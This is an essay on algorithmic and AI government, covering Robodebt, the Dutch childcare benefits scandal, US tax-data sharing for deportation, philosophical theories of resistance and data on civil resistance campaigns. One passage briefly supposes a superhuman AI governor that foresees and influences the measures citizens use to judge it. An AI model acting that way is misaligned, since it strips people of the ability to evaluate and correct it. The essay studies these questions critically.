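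These studies are hard to reconcile with the use reading of holder-independence, which holds that any government able to control its citizens will do so. They fit the capacity reading better, because so many kinds of government have acquired the tools. But research on internet shutdowns and the treatment of dissidents can miss other forms of control, such as the benefits systems through which two democracies did serious harm to their citizens.

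### Robodebt in Australia

In 2015 Australia's conservative government approved a scheme, later called Robodebt, to recover benefits that it believed people had received by mistake or through fraud. Officials in the Department of Human Services had proposed it, and Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, took it to cabinet. The government expected it to save more than a billion Australian dollars.

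Claimants had to report their earnings every fortnight, because each payment depended on that fortnight's earnings. Robodebt divided annual income figures from the tax office evenly across the year's fortnights and compared the averages with the claimants' reports. If the figures differed, the claimant had to explain why, sometimes by finding payslips several years old. If the claimant didn't reply or couldn't prove their actual earnings, the system could calculate a debt from the average.

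Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then received benefits for the other half and truthfully reported no earnings. Her A$26,000 income averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the whole year. If her benefit fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned, the system would calculate that she was overpaid A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights she received benefits. It would bill her A$6,500, although she owed nothing.

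Before Robodebt, the department opened about 20,000 of these cases a year, and staff often checked earnings with employers. At its peak, the scheme opened about 20,000 a week. The Federal Court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Families told a royal commission about relatives who killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

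Government lawyers had advised the department in 2014 that averaging income in this way did not comply with the law, but the proposal that reached cabinet said no change in the law was needed. The royal commission concluded that Morrison had allowed cabinet to be misled, which he denies. In 2017 Colleen Taylor, an official who worked on the debts, warned senior managers that the scheme was treating people unfairly.

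From 2017, members of an administrative tribunal also ruled that an average couldn't prove a debt. Each ruling helped only the person who had appealed, and the tribunal did not publish the rulings. An appeal by the department could have produced a ruling that applied to everyone, but the department did not appeal and went on sending demands to other people. It also gave misleading information to the ombudsman investigating the scheme. After one claimant criticised the scheme in a newspaper, the government gave a journalist details of her record.

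Legal aid lawyers finally forced the government to act by taking a case to the Federal Court for Deanna Amato, a claimant whose tax refund it had seized. In November 2019 the government stopped relying on income averages alone, then conceded that her debt was unlawful. It announced refunds the following year. After winning the 2022 election, the Labor Party set up the royal commission, which called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in its 2023 report.

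### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance and checks afterwards whether parents were entitled to it. In 2013 the press reported that gangs had brought people from Bulgaria to claim Dutch benefits fraudulently. Parliament demanded tougher action, and Prime Minister Mark Rutte led a committee of ministers on fraud. The government expected the tax authority's extra checks to recover enough money to cover their cost.

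The Dutch tax authority began using a model that learned from past childcare benefit applications to score new ones for risk. Officials then examined the applications with the highest scores. One factor in the score was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and the Dutch data protection authority later ruled that using this factor was unlawful and discriminatory. According to Amnesty International, the officials did not know why the model had given an application a high score.

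The model helped decide whom officials investigated, but the worst financial damage came from a repayment rule. If parents could not prove they had paid their full share of the childcare costs, the authority could demand the whole year's benefit back. For example, a mother who had received €12,000 and lacked a receipt for €300 might have to repay all €12,000. Another team stopped payments to groups of parents because it suspected the agencies that had arranged their childcare.

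By 2025 the government had recognised about 40,000 parents as victims, some of whom had lost their homes or jobs. Nobody knows how many of the victims the model had selected, because the authority also found cases through tips and investigations of agencies.

Many parents appealed, but the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted the strict repayment rule for years. Parents also struggled to get their complete files from the tax authority. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of 232 families, and one of the authority's lawyers, Sandra Palmen, wrote a memo advising it to compensate parents. Her managers did not follow the advice, and the public did not learn of the memo until 2020.

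Eva González Pérez, a lawyer who represented some of the parents, kept pursuing the matter. Members of parliament and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws uncovered more evidence. The Council of State abandoned its strict interpretation in October 2019. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee's report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, blamed ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. Rutte's government resigned in January 2021, but his party won the election two months later and he remained prime minister.

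### What caused the harm

Neither scandal involved an AI system that came to use control as a means to its goal. Robodebt applied fixed arithmetic, with no machine learning. The Dutch model did learn from data, and its use of nationality made the investigations discriminatory, but people had written the repayment rule and courts had approved it.

The case for optimisation is stronger if the term includes what the institutions were doing. Both governments set financial goals for their anti-fraud work and gave far less weight to the harm from false accusations. If an Australian paid a debt she did not owe, the payment would count towards the expected savings. An agency that kept whichever AI system recovered the most money could repeat this mistake.

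Political pressure explains why both governments looked so hard for overpayments, but it explains less about how many people were affected in Australia. Robodebt was opening 20,000 cases a week, about 50 times the department's previous rate. To carry out the same crackdown with human staff, ministers would have had to hire many more people and give them time to make the calls.

The removal of caseworkers also mattered more in Australia than in the Netherlands. An official who phoned the student's employer would have learned that she earned nothing while she was on benefits. But Australian officials had sometimes used averages before Robodebt, so the bad method did not begin with automation. In the Netherlands, officials examined the applications the model had selected and still enforced the repayment rule, so their involvement did not protect the parents when they had no power, or no wish,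 to depart from it.

Livermore is right that governments need people who can object. Taylor, Palmen, tribunal members and an ombudsman all did, but their objections failed for years because the people who received them could ignore them or limit their effect. The turning point in both countries came when a court that the government had to obey stopped accepting its position, or was about to reject it.

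Robodebt continued under three prime ministers from the same coalition, and the Dutch approach continued after most of Rutte's coalition partners changed. Ministers who inherit such a scheme also inherit its expected savings, which gives them a reason not to examine it closely. These cases give limited support to the idea that control can grow whoever governs. But the governments had similar aims, and Australia decided to hold a royal commission after a change of government.

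The scandals therefore support parts of several views. People chose the aims, and automation let the Australian government pursue them on a much larger scale. But people also chose the methods, so the scandals do not show what an AI system free to choose its own methods would have done.

### Tax records and deportation in the United States

Recent events in the United States show what can happen when a new government inherits information collected for another purpose. In the 1970s, Congress strengthened the confidentiality of tax records after Nixon's White House tried to use the tax system against his opponents. For many years, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) encouraged immigrants without legal status to file tax returns, and they had good reason to expect immigration officers would not see those returns.

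On 20 March 2025 President Donald Trump issued an executive order against "information silos". It told agencies to let federal officials chosen by the president or agency heads have full access to unclassified records, and to seek unrestricted access to data from state programmes that receive federal money. Its stated purpose was to find waste, fraud and abuse.

In April, the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security agreed on a procedure for immigration officers to request taxpayers' addresses from the IRS. The acting head of the IRS decided to resign soon afterwards. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) later asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people, and in August the IRS supplied about 47,000. ICE had also agreed to pay the software company Palantir about $30 million for a system to help identify and track people for deportation.

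In May 2025, a federal judge declined to block the agreement to share tax records. In November, another judge, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, suspended the transfers in a separate case after finding that the IRS had probably broken confidentiality law. The government already had the records, so the dispute was over whether it could use them in this way.

Matching names to addresses doesn't require advanced AI, and the government says it is enforcing immigration law. Even so, the case closely resembles the imaginary procurement system that passes from one government to another. Governments before 2025 could have found people through the same tax records, but they kept those records largely separate from immigration enforcement. A new government decided to use them.

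The policy may also make the records less useful. Immigrants who fear that a tax return will lead to deportation have a reason to stop filing or to give an old address. The IRS would then collect less tax, and immigration officers would find fewer people the next time they requested its records.

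## When resistance to government by AI would be justified

An immigrant who stops filing tax returns because immigration officers may read them breaks the law to keep information from the state. Whether she is justified depends partly on how just her deportation would be and partly on why anyone owes the state obedience. Philosophers have justified the duty to obey in several ways, each of which sets different limits on it. Nearly all of these philosophers were thinking of human rulers, whom people could persuade, shame, frighten or replace.

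*On the nature of the right to resist*, a doctoral thesis by Claret (2023), describes a problem for these theories. If each citizen decides whether the state has violated her rights, the state has no authority, because anyone can escape a law by believing that it violates her rights. If the state decides, her rights don't limit it. Claret thinks nobody has solved this problem. AI could make it worse if a government used the same model to decide cases and to review complaints about those decisions.

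### A trust that rulers can break

In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1690), John Locke treated government as a trust. People give their rulers power to protect their lives, liberty and property, and rulers who turn that power against them forfeit it. The people may then set up a new government, by force if necessary. Locke wrote that "the people shall be judge" of whether rulers have broken their trust, because whoever appoints a trustee must be able to dismiss him.

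Some of the breaches on Locke's list apply fairly directly to government by AI. Locke says people need not obey laws made by someone they never appointed to make them. He also says a ruler destroys the legislature if he lets it remain but denies it the freedom to debate or the time to do its work properly. A parliament that passed hundreds of AI-drafted bills a year without reading them would come close to this, even though nobody had stopped it from meeting.

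For Locke, legislators also break their trust if they hand anyone absolute power over people's lives, whether through "ambition, fear, folly or corruption". A well-meaning cabinet and parliament could do this out of folly, by giving an AI system unlimited authority over taxes, benefits and policing because rival countries were doing the same. They would then have lost their right to rule, even if they never wanted to oppress anybody. Albania's plan falls far short of this because it leaves the final decisions to a commission.

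Critics also told Locke that his doctrine would lead to constant rebellion. He replied that people put up with many mistakes, bad laws and injustices to a few scattered individuals, and rebel only when "a long train of abuses" shows them where their rulers are heading. This slowness to rebel was reassuring in 1690, but it is a weakness when software does the harm. Robodebt wronged Australians through letters sent to each person separately, so many people could have lived under the scheme for years without seeing that the harm was widespread.

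Locke allowed people to infer their rulers' intentions from the general course of events. But if control grows through thousands of separate decisions to automate, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, there may be no intention to infer. Rulers can also break their trust through folly, but Locke mostly expected people to act on evidence of bad faith.

### Disobedience in a nearly just society

Most people who object to a government algorithm do not want a new government. *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, an extract from *A Theory of Justice* (1971), is about citizens who accept their constitution but find a particular law or policy seriously unjust. Rawls confined his theory to "nearly just" societies, which he thought had to be democratic. In his theory, protesters break the law openly and accept the punishment to show the majority that they are sincere and to ask it to reconsider.

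Rawls set three main conditions for justified protest, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience*. The protest should target a serious and long-standing injustice that people can recognise from principles they already share. It should be a last resort. Minorities with equally good complaints should coordinate so that they do not undermine one another. Rawls treated such conditions as presumptions that an extreme case could override.

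Of the conditions for justified civil disobedience, the requirement that the injustice be clear is the hardest to apply to AI. Rawls had in mind wrongs such as denying a minority the vote, which anyone can see without "an informed examination of institutional effects". He thought civil disobedience was usually the wrong way to oppose tax and economic policies, because judging whether they are just takes statistics and theory. The Dutch childcare model used nationality to help choose whom officials investigated. This was plainly unequal treatment, but somebody had to examine the model to find it. On a strict reading of the condition, parents could not have justified civil disobedience until investigators had exposed the wrong. The condition could be revised to let people disobey to demand disclosure when a government refuses to explain a system that affects basic liberties.

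Rawls's theory can apply to government by software, even though software has no sense of justice, because his protesters are addressing other citizens. A sit-in at a benefits office can work as long as voters can make ministers change the system. If voters have lost that power, the society is no longer nearly just and the theory stops applying. Rawls did not work out when people may resist a worse regime, but he thought militant action was sometimes right. He also thought that if any means of overturning a corrupt system are justified, nonviolent ones surely are.

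The immigrant who quietly stops filing is not practising civil disobedience, since she is not addressing anybody. Rawls called secret refusal on grounds of conscience "conscientious evasion", and gave covert breaches of a fugitive slave law as an example. The immigrant may not fit that term either, because she may only want to protect herself. Rawls also discussed open refusal, and thought that a soldier given a plainly immoral order need not obey it while he waits for an appeal. The same would apply to an engineer whom a ministry told to build a list of peaceful protesters for arrest.

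Later writers have objected to the conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nobody can say exactly when people have reached their last resort, because they can always send another petition. Some writers also require a good chance of success, although disobedience can seem most justified when a government has stopped listening and success is unlikely. Even a hopeless protest may delay harm to the government's victims.

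Robert Jubb objects to judging a whole regime as either legitimate or illegitimate. A government can have a democratic mandate and still fail to protect some citizens' basic liberties. His approach suits AI well, because a state with fair elections may run a benefits system that nobody can hold to account. Citizens could then have good reason to defy that system while still owing obedience to parliament.

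Candice Delmas argues in *A Duty to Resist* (2018) that resistance can be an obligation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that the usual reasons for obeying the law, such as fairness and the duty to help people in danger, also require people to resist injustice, sometimes by uncivil means. Suppose an automated system keeps taxes down by billing innocent claimants. Taxpayers who are never billed still gain from the claimants' mistreatment, so fairness gives them a reason to help end it.

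The duty to help people in danger would be strongest for insiders. On Delmas's account, a colleague who had read Sandra Palmen's memo about the Dutch parents might have had a duty to leak it. It is hard to say how much she should have risked, since she could have lost her career while millions of other citizens risked nothing. Automation also leaves fewer people with inside knowledge, so the duty would fall on fewer people.

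### Defending people against officials and machines

In *When All Else Fails* (2018), the philosopher Jason Brennan justifies resistance by the ordinary morality of defending oneself and others, without any appeal to the majority. Someone may deceive, obstruct or even kill a private attacker if that is necessary to save an innocent person from serious enough harm. Brennan argues that the same conditions apply to resisting government officials, including those of a democracy, because their office gives them no special immunity. The defender aims to stop a particular wrong, and she need not accept punishment or seek to change the law.

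Replacing an official with software removes one reason for restraint. An official may be acting in good faith, and anyone who injures him has to justify harming a person. Disabling a program does no such harm, assuming the program has no interests of its own. But other people may depend on it. Suppose a system wrongly docks the benefits of 1,000 people each week and correctly pays 200,000 others. A technician who shut it down would protect the first group but leave the second without money. Blocking only the deductions would be much easier to defend.

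Brennan's view also requires that defensive action be necessary. The victim of a beating cannot wait for a judge, but someone wrongly told they owe a debt usually has time to appeal. His argument is therefore strongest when software acts faster than any legal remedy could. The clearest case would be an autonomous weapon about to fire on a peaceful crowd.

People can misjudge these situations, and complicated software makes that more likely. A passer-by who sees a police officer beating a handcuffed man has a good idea of what is happening, but a clerk who sees a program reject a single claim may not know whether the rejection was wrong. Brennan's principle does not permit her to act on a guess.

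### Arguments against a right of revolution

Thomas Hobbes, who published *Leviathan* in 1651 after years of civil war in England, thought almost any government better than none. In his account, people agree with one another to authorise a sovereign. The sovereign is not a party to that agreement and so cannot break it, and subjects who rebel risk a return to general war. This reasoning would apply to an AI sovereign as much as to a king or an assembly, as long as the AI kept the peace.

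Hobbes allowed two exceptions to the duty to obey. People never give up the right to defend their own bodies, and they owe obedience only while the sovereign has the power to protect them. The second exception could matter in a state that no longer needed its citizens' work. If that state guarded its data centres but lost other districts to gangs, people in those districts would no longer owe it obedience. But Hobbes was writing about rulers who cannot protect their subjects, and it is less clear what he would have said about a government that could protect them but didn't.

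Immanuel Kant denied that people may overthrow even a tyrant. In essays of the 1790s and *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he argued that a constitution could not consistently contain a right to revolt. Somebody would have to judge between the people and the highest authority, and that judge would then be the highest authority. But he thought subjects should refuse to do what is immoral in itself and should be free to criticise their rulers in print. He called the "freedom of the pen" the only safeguard of the people's rights.

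AI could remove that safeguard, since criticism achieves nothing if a filter stops it from reaching anyone. Kant also held that a plan affecting other people's rights is wrong if it can succeed only in secret, which counts against some kinds of automated rule. He used this test to condemn conspirators. A government could pass it by publishing its rules on benefit fraud while keeping the details of its checks private, but would fail if it had to hide what it was punishing people for. Even then, Kant would have told its citizens to protest rather than revolt.

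Some constitutions contain a right to resist, which Kant thought impossible. Since 1968, Germany's Basic Law has allowed all Germans to resist anyone who tries to abolish the constitutional order, if no other remedy is available. Portugal's constitution lets people resist orders that violate their rights, and repel aggression by force when they cannot turn to the authorities. The German clause protects the existing order, so it would not help somebody who merely thought an algorithm unjust. It also applies only against a person who attacks that order, and a slow handover of decisions to software may involve no such person. If an attack succeeded, there might be no independent court left to recognise the right. The clause may do more good before an attack, by reminding soldiers and officials that they owe their loyalty to the constitution.

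Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, propose a narrower right for the United States, to refuse by lawful means to submit to government algorithms that impose an orthodoxy or intrude on conscience. They derive it from early Calvinist writers, who held that a king who broke his covenant with the people lost his claim to obedience. They distinguish this right from rebellion, and admit that American constitutional law does not formally recognise a right to resist in the older sense. But courts already let people challenge a state action before it harms them if they face a credible threat of punishment.

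One precedent that Mei and Broyde cite is a 1943 case in which the Supreme Court let the children of Jehovah's Witnesses refuse to salute the flag at school. They also report that several school districts have introduced AI mental-health chatbots for pupils. If a school required pupils to use one, a family might have a good case for refusing to let software give its child moral guidance.

The argument from conscience is weaker for someone with a false debt, because a debt notice does not require her to believe anything. A right to refuse also does little for people who have no alternative. The family can ask for a human counsellor, but a claimant who refuses to deal with an automated benefits office may go without benefits. Mei and Broyde partly address this problem with a second principle, under which local bodies such as tenant councils could reject an algorithm for everyone they represent.

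### A governor that rules well

Most of these theories begin with a government that does something wrong. But even if an AI system governs fairly, makes fewer mistakes than officials did and does not act in its own interest, people may still ask whether they have to obey it.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority gives the best reason to defer to an AI that judges better than we do. On his "service conception", someone has authority over you if you would act better on the reasons you already have by following their directives than by relying on your own judgement. Suppose a doctor wants to give each donated kidney to the right patient. Her choices are right 80% of the time and an AI system's are right 95% of the time. If she overrides the system whenever she disagrees with it, she will still be right only 80% of the time, so she will serve her aim better by following it.

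Raz denied that people have a general duty to obey the law, even in a just state, although Claret presents him as a radical defender of obedience, for whom a right to rule entails a duty to obey. On his account, authority varies by person and by subject. An expert on medicines, for example, owes a drug regulator less deference than other people do. Raz also made an exception for matters in which deciding for yourself is more important than deciding well. So the system that allocates kidneys would have no authority over whom anyone marries, however good its predictions were.

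People must also be able to tell whether the system serves them. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of legitimate government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds. In Raz's theory, people don't have to understand an authority's reasoning, but they do have to judge its record. That could be very difficult if the system were far more capable than they are. Its policies might change society so much that nobody could tell what would have happened without them, and it could foresee and influence the measures people used to judge it.

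Rost separates reasoning that people cannot see from reasoning they could not follow even if they saw all of it. COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate whether offenders will commit more crimes, is an example of the first. It is a simple statistical model whose workings are hidden because its developer claimed a trade secret. Disclosure or better tools could in principle solve that problem, but they would not help people understand an AI governor whose decisions depended on thoughts no human could have.

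Checks on such a governor would also tend to fail together, because explanations, hearings and penalties all become less useful if nobody can evaluate what it does. Rost reaches this conclusion even on the generous assumptions that the AI tries to do its job, has limited powers and needs regular reauthorisation. By contrast, if a central bank explains itself badly, legislators who understand inflation can still question it and replace its head.

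One could object that criteria taken from democratic theory were bound to reject a superhuman ruler. Rost replies that the criteria do not condemn everything, since they give mixed results for existing institutions. That is fair, but it does not show that people should value reasons they can understand above good results. Someone who cares mostly about results could still accept another of Rost's suggestions, that AI authority be limited to areas where people can check the outcomes. Inspectors can measure a benefits system's error rate by reviewing a sample of cases, but they have no comparable way to check a thirty-year plan for the whole economy.

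John Danaher raised a related worry in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), which uses "algocracy" more broadly than Livermore does, to mean government by algorithms in general. He argued that even if algorithms make better decisions, people lose the chance to take part in those decisions and understand them, which makes the process less legitimate. By "resistance" Danaher meant keeping algorithms out of public decisions. He doubted that this would succeed without giving up other things people value, and he was no more hopeful about finding ways to accommodate algorithms.

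Danaher modelled his argument on the work of David Estlund, who used the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the belief that knowing better gives someone the right to command. A doctor who is right about your diet still has no right to lock your fridge. A person can therefore accept that an AI system is wiser than any parliament, and would make a good adviser, but still deny that it should rule.

Pettit's idea of non-domination leads to a similar result for a different reason. In his view, even a kind governor dominates citizens who have no control over it. The usual remedy is to change the oversight or replace the officials. Rost points out that neither would work if the domination came from the difference in ability between the AI and the citizens, and thinks Pettit's theory would need new work to cover this case.

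None of this would justify an uprising against a benevolent AI governor. Estlund's and Pettit's arguments give people grounds for complaint, but a revolution would kill some of them to remove a danger that might never arise. It would be more proportionate to demand a court that can overrule the system, an expiry date for its powers and enough trained people to take over its work. A governor that meant well would have little reason to refuse. If it or its operators did refuse, people would have better grounds for stronger measures.

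### The case for acting early

The right moment to resist is hard to choose. Locke mocked the idea that people must wait until a tyranny is complete, comparing it to telling them to "first be slaves, and then to take care of their liberty". He argued that people have a right to prevent tyranny as well as to escape it. Theories of justified revolution usually borrow the conditions for a just war, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives as a just cause, proportionate means, last resort and a reasonable chance of success. People under a clumsy dictatorship may have time to try everything else and still have a chance of winning, but if the state's control keeps growing, that chance may be gone by the time they have tried the alternatives.

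A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose tyranny would cost a country 100, in whatever unit one likes, and organised resistance costs 10 whether or not it succeeds. Resistance has a 40% chance of success now, but only 5% after the tyranny has arrived. Let p be the chance of tyranny if nobody resists. The expected costs are:

acting now: 10 + 0.6 × 100 × p = 10 + 60p

waiting: 100p

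People who wait will not resist later, because they would lose 10 for a 5% chance of preventing a loss of 100, and that chance is worth only 5. If p is the chance of tyranny, the expected loss is 100p from waiting and 10 + 60p from acting now. Acting now therefore has the lower expected loss if p is above 25%.

The result depends on how far the chance of success falls. If it fell only to 30%, late resistance would be worthwhile. The expected loss from waiting would then be 80p, because if the tyranny came, people would lose 10 by resisting and still have a 70% chance of losing 100.

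| Chance of success later | Expected cost of waiting | Acting now pays if the chance of tyranny is above |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70p | Never |
| 30% | 80p | 50% |
| 20% | 90p | 33% |
| 10% or less | 100p | 25% |

If resistance will work just as well later, people should wait and see whether they need it. This reasoning leaves out what they would suffer under a tyranny before ending it, which is a reason to act sooner. A government can make waiting safer. For example, if its surveillance powers expire every two years unless parliament renews them, opponents have less reason to fear that this year is their last chance.

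### Why the calculation does not justify a revolt

Calculations like this would justify a revolt against almost any government. Someone who believed that an AI tyranny could last for centuries might put its harm at 1,000 instead of 100. Late resistance would then be worthwhile too, but acting now would still be worthwhile if the chance of tyranny were above about 2.8%, and few governments could prove that the risk they posed was lower. Rulers could use the same reasoning to lock up their opponents, who might also become tyrants.

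Nobody has measured any of these numbers either. If resistance now had a 20% chance of success instead of 40%, the threshold would double to 50%. If the chance stayed at 40% but the harm from resisting were 30 instead of 10, the threshold would be 75%. People who already hate the government will be tempted to pick the figures that favour revolt, and a single group of them can start one. If 20 groups each had an independent 5% chance of badly overestimating the danger, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would.

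Even with perfect estimates, most early revolts could be mistakes. The calculation favors acting at a 30% chance of tyranny, but seven out of ten such governments would never have become tyrannies. A revolt might also create the tyranny it was meant to prevent, because the government cracks down or the rebels turn out to be worse. If a revolt had a 10% chance of doing this in a country that would otherwise have stayed free, the expected harm of acting now would rise to 20 + 50p and the threshold to 40%.

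The calculation also adds up everybody's losses as if they belonged to one person. Those losses, set at 10, may include the deaths of conscripts, police officers and bystanders who never agreed to take the risk. People may risk their own lives on a 40% chance of success, but they need a much better justification for risking their neighbours' lives. Locke made the people as a whole the judge of their rulers, which is very different from letting a small group act on a forecast.

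Counting consequences can also mislead people into giving in. Sunstein (2025), in *Is Resistance Futile?*, asks what people and institutions should do when opposing tyranny or illegality might turn out badly. He discusses the law firms, universities and individuals that the Trump administration tried to punish in 2025, and connects their dilemma to an old debate in moral philosophy. An act utilitarian judges each act by its own results, so a law firm might give in because resisting would lose it clients and change nothing. A rule utilitarian follows the rule that would do the most good if everyone followed it, which might be that all firms should refuse. A deontologist holds that some demands are wrong to obey whatever the consequences.

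The distinction helps decide when resistance should begin. If people followed a rule that let anyone revolt on a 25% forecast, the result would be disastrous. Officials could follow a rule of refusing unlawful orders from the start without that result, and they would not need a forecast.

Lawful and reversible resistance escapes most of these objections. Suppose a campaign of lawsuits, boycotts and lobbying does the country 1 unit of harm and has a 10% chance of preventing tyranny. It is worthwhile if the chance of tyranny is above 10%, and if the fear turns out to be baseless, the country has lost 1 unit. This reasoning would justify lawsuits against almost any government, but that is no great worry because free countries already allow them. A court that wrongly suspends a database can reinstate it. Judges and voters who disagree with the campaign can reject its demands, so other citizens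 have some say in the outcome.

Many of the demands also make sense even if nobody expects tyranny. Requiring a judge's approval before officials search tax records would protect people from careless clerks as well as from future dictators. Other people still suffer some harm, because a suspended fraud system lets some fraud through and a boycott can hurt staff who had no part in the decision. Unlike a death, though, these harms are usually small enough to compensate.

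### What people would be resisting

If control grows whoever is in power, resistance has to target the system itself, not only the rulers. A revolution that left the databases, models and permissions in place would do all the harm of a revolt and still give new rulers the same means of control. East Germans seem to have understood this. In December 1989, after their long-time leader had fallen, they began occupying Stasi offices to stop the staff from destroying files. The government shut the Stasi down early the next year.

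How far citizens may go in resisting depends on which reading of holder-independence is true. If only the capacity reading is true, citizens of a scrupulous government would still have Pettit's complaint, which would justify demanding that the government delete data and limit access, but would hardly justify a revolt. If the use reading is also true, they would have grounds to insist on dismantling the systems even under rulers they liked. They would also have to replace any useful work the systems did, or people who depend on it, such as pensioners, would suffer.

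If optimisation is what leads to control, citizens can resist the goal and permissions that someone has set for each system, rather than government by AI as a whole. As long as officials can change these settings, citizens can reasonably start by demanding that they do. If the problem is that AI replaces officials who could refuse an order, those still in such posts have the strongest reason to resist, and they can begin by opposing their own replacement.

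The rentier argument gives the strongest reason to act early. Strikes lose their force as AI takes over citizens' work, so citizens' chance of success could fall to that in the bottom row of the table. This is a good reason for them to bargain hard for rights and a share in controlling AI while their work still matters, but the objections to a violent revolt still apply.

If the outcome depends on who governs, the older theories need little change. People may remove rulers who break their trust, and may keep the software if the new rulers accept limits on its use. If AI controls people less well than its promoters claim, resisting later will not be much harder than resisting now, which weakens the case for using force early. But a system that fails to control people can still give them good reason to resist, as Iran's cameras did.

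## Which forms of resistance would still work

The best-known account of how resistance works comes from the American political scientist Gene Sharp, who argued in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973) that rulers have no power of their own. They depend on other people to accept their authority, run their offices, pay their taxes and punish their opponents. These people may obey out of fear or habit, but they can stop, and if enough of them do, the government can't govern. Sharp listed 198 methods of nonviolent action, from mock funerals to general strikes.

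The Norwegian peace researcher Johan Galtung saw a limit to this idea, because some rulers do not depend on the people they oppress. A government that wants a minority's land and has no use for its labour loses little if the minority goes on strike. Galtung thought such a group needed allies among people whose cooperation the government depended on. If AI took over most work, most citizens could end up in that minority's position.

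### Campaigns since 1900

Sharp relied on historical examples. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Chenoweth and Stephan, 2011) compared campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to bring down a government, end an occupation or win independence. It concluded that nonviolent campaigns had been more than twice as effective as violent ones. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) extended the count to 2019, and the first three rows of the table cover the 565 campaigns that had ended by then. A campaign counts as a success if it brings down the government or wins independence within a year of its peak.

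| Outcome | Nonviolent campaigns | Violent campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 51% | 26% |
| Limited success | 16% | 12% |
| Failure | 33% | 61% |
| Success since 2010 | Under 34% | 8% |

Chenoweth argues that nonviolent campaigns succeed more often than violent ones largely because more of the government's supporters defect. They tend to attract more people from more parts of society, which gives them more ways to win over the soldiers, officials and business owners a government relies on. In Serbia in 2000, security forces refused orders to shoot demonstrators. In South Africa, strikes, boycotts and foreign sanctions led many white business owners to support the anti-apartheid movement. During Sudan's 2019 revolution, unions and professional associations stopped cooperating with the government.

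A large crowd does not guarantee success. Many American activists have adopted a "3.5% rule", which holds that a government will fall once that share of the population joins sustained peaceful protest. *Why the 3.5% Rule is the Wrong Metric for The Defiance* (2026) points out that Bahrain's democracy movement failed even though more than 6% of the population took part. Chenoweth thinks organisation and momentum probably matter as much as size.

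### Why campaigns now fail more often

From the 1960s until about 2010, more than 40% of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, and in the 1990s the figure reached 65%. According to Waging Nonviolence (2017), Chenoweth suggested one explanation for the fall since then, which is that governments had become better at keeping elites loyal, infiltrating and dividing movements, and defending their legitimacy in public. An infiltrator can also provoke protesters into violence before the movement has enough support to survive it.

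In the 2020 article, Chenoweth puts more weight on changes in the movements than on better repression. Average peak participation in a campaign fell from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% after 2010. Organisers rely heavily on marches, which they can arrange online at short notice, and neglect general strikes, which do more economic damage. Organising online also makes surveillance easier. The share of nonviolent movements with a violent fringe rose from about a third to more than half. These causes are hard to separate from better repression, since people may stay at home because the police can identify them, and police agents may have started some of the violence.

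*Mass protests that led to regime change had their heyday* describes a study of autocracies from 1900 to 2019 that found an even sharper break. Mass mobilisation made a transition to democracy more likely only between the early 1980s and about 2011. Before 1980, mass movements often brought down rulers without producing democracy. Since 2011, they have not been systematically linked even to a ruler's fall. The researchers say they are not certain why.

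More recent figures leave it unclear how often nonviolent resistance fails. Chenoweth and Cebul (2026), in *Why Gen-Z Is Rising*, count 91 successes among 199 nonviolent campaigns between 1990 and 2020, or 46%. The Ash Center's *Nonviolent Action Lab*, where both work, estimates that about 90% of mass movements demanding democracy have failed since 2010, but this covers a later period and a narrower group of movements. In 2025, youth-led protests helped bring down governments in Nepal and Madagascar, although the army took power in Madagascar. In Tanzania, a crackdown killed more than a thousand people. Race Maksimovic (2026), in *Does nonviolent action still work?*, blames the recent failures on an "innovation gap" and denies that they show nonviolent struggle is outdated.

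### Doubts about the data

Critics question whether nonviolent campaigns ever had such a large advantage. Three Acres and Cow's *Who benefits from strong but false claims about the empirical success* (2025) quotes the writer Ben Case, who objects that the original data compare armed struggle with civilian struggle and include no measure of riots. The data therefore can't show whether a movement that riots does worse than one that stays peaceful.

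The data may also leave out many failures. Dworschak argues in *Civil resistance in the streetlight* (2023) that a failed guerrilla war gets into the historical record more easily than a failed protest movement. The political scientist Fabrice Lehoucq looked for missing campaigns in South America and found 13. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those succeeded. In Dworschak's simulations, adding a single failed nonviolent campaign was enough, on average, to overturn the book's main statistical finding.

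*How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* (Crabtree and Holbein, 2026) says that Chenoweth and Stephan's book misreported some results in ways that favoured its conclusion, and that the data give no clear basis for calling nonviolent campaigns substantially more effective than violent ones. The paper adds that this is not evidence that nonviolence backfires. Chenoweth and Stephan published an erratum and corrected tables in April 2026.

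These criticisms weaken the comparison with violence more than they weaken Sharp's idea that rulers depend on cooperation. More importantly for this question, almost every campaign in the data faced a government that needed human workers and soldiers, so past success rates are a poor guide to resisting a government that needed neither.

### The claim that revolt will become impossible

Some people conclude that citizens may soon lose the ability to overthrow a government. They argue that revolts have worked partly because a crowd can defeat armed soldiers by outnumbering them. Soldiers who expect the government to fall also have a reason to change sides, which makes its fall more likely. Strikes add pressure by stopping production.

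Advanced AI could make these forms of resistance ineffective. An employer could dismiss every striker without losing output. Armed drones would not change sides, and the government could replace any that a crowd destroyed. It might also use surveillance to find the organisers before a crowd formed. Voting for a generous income would not help for long, because people could not defend elections if the government later cancelled them. On this view, no crowd would be large enough to force the government to give way, and people should secure their position while they can still threaten to revolt.

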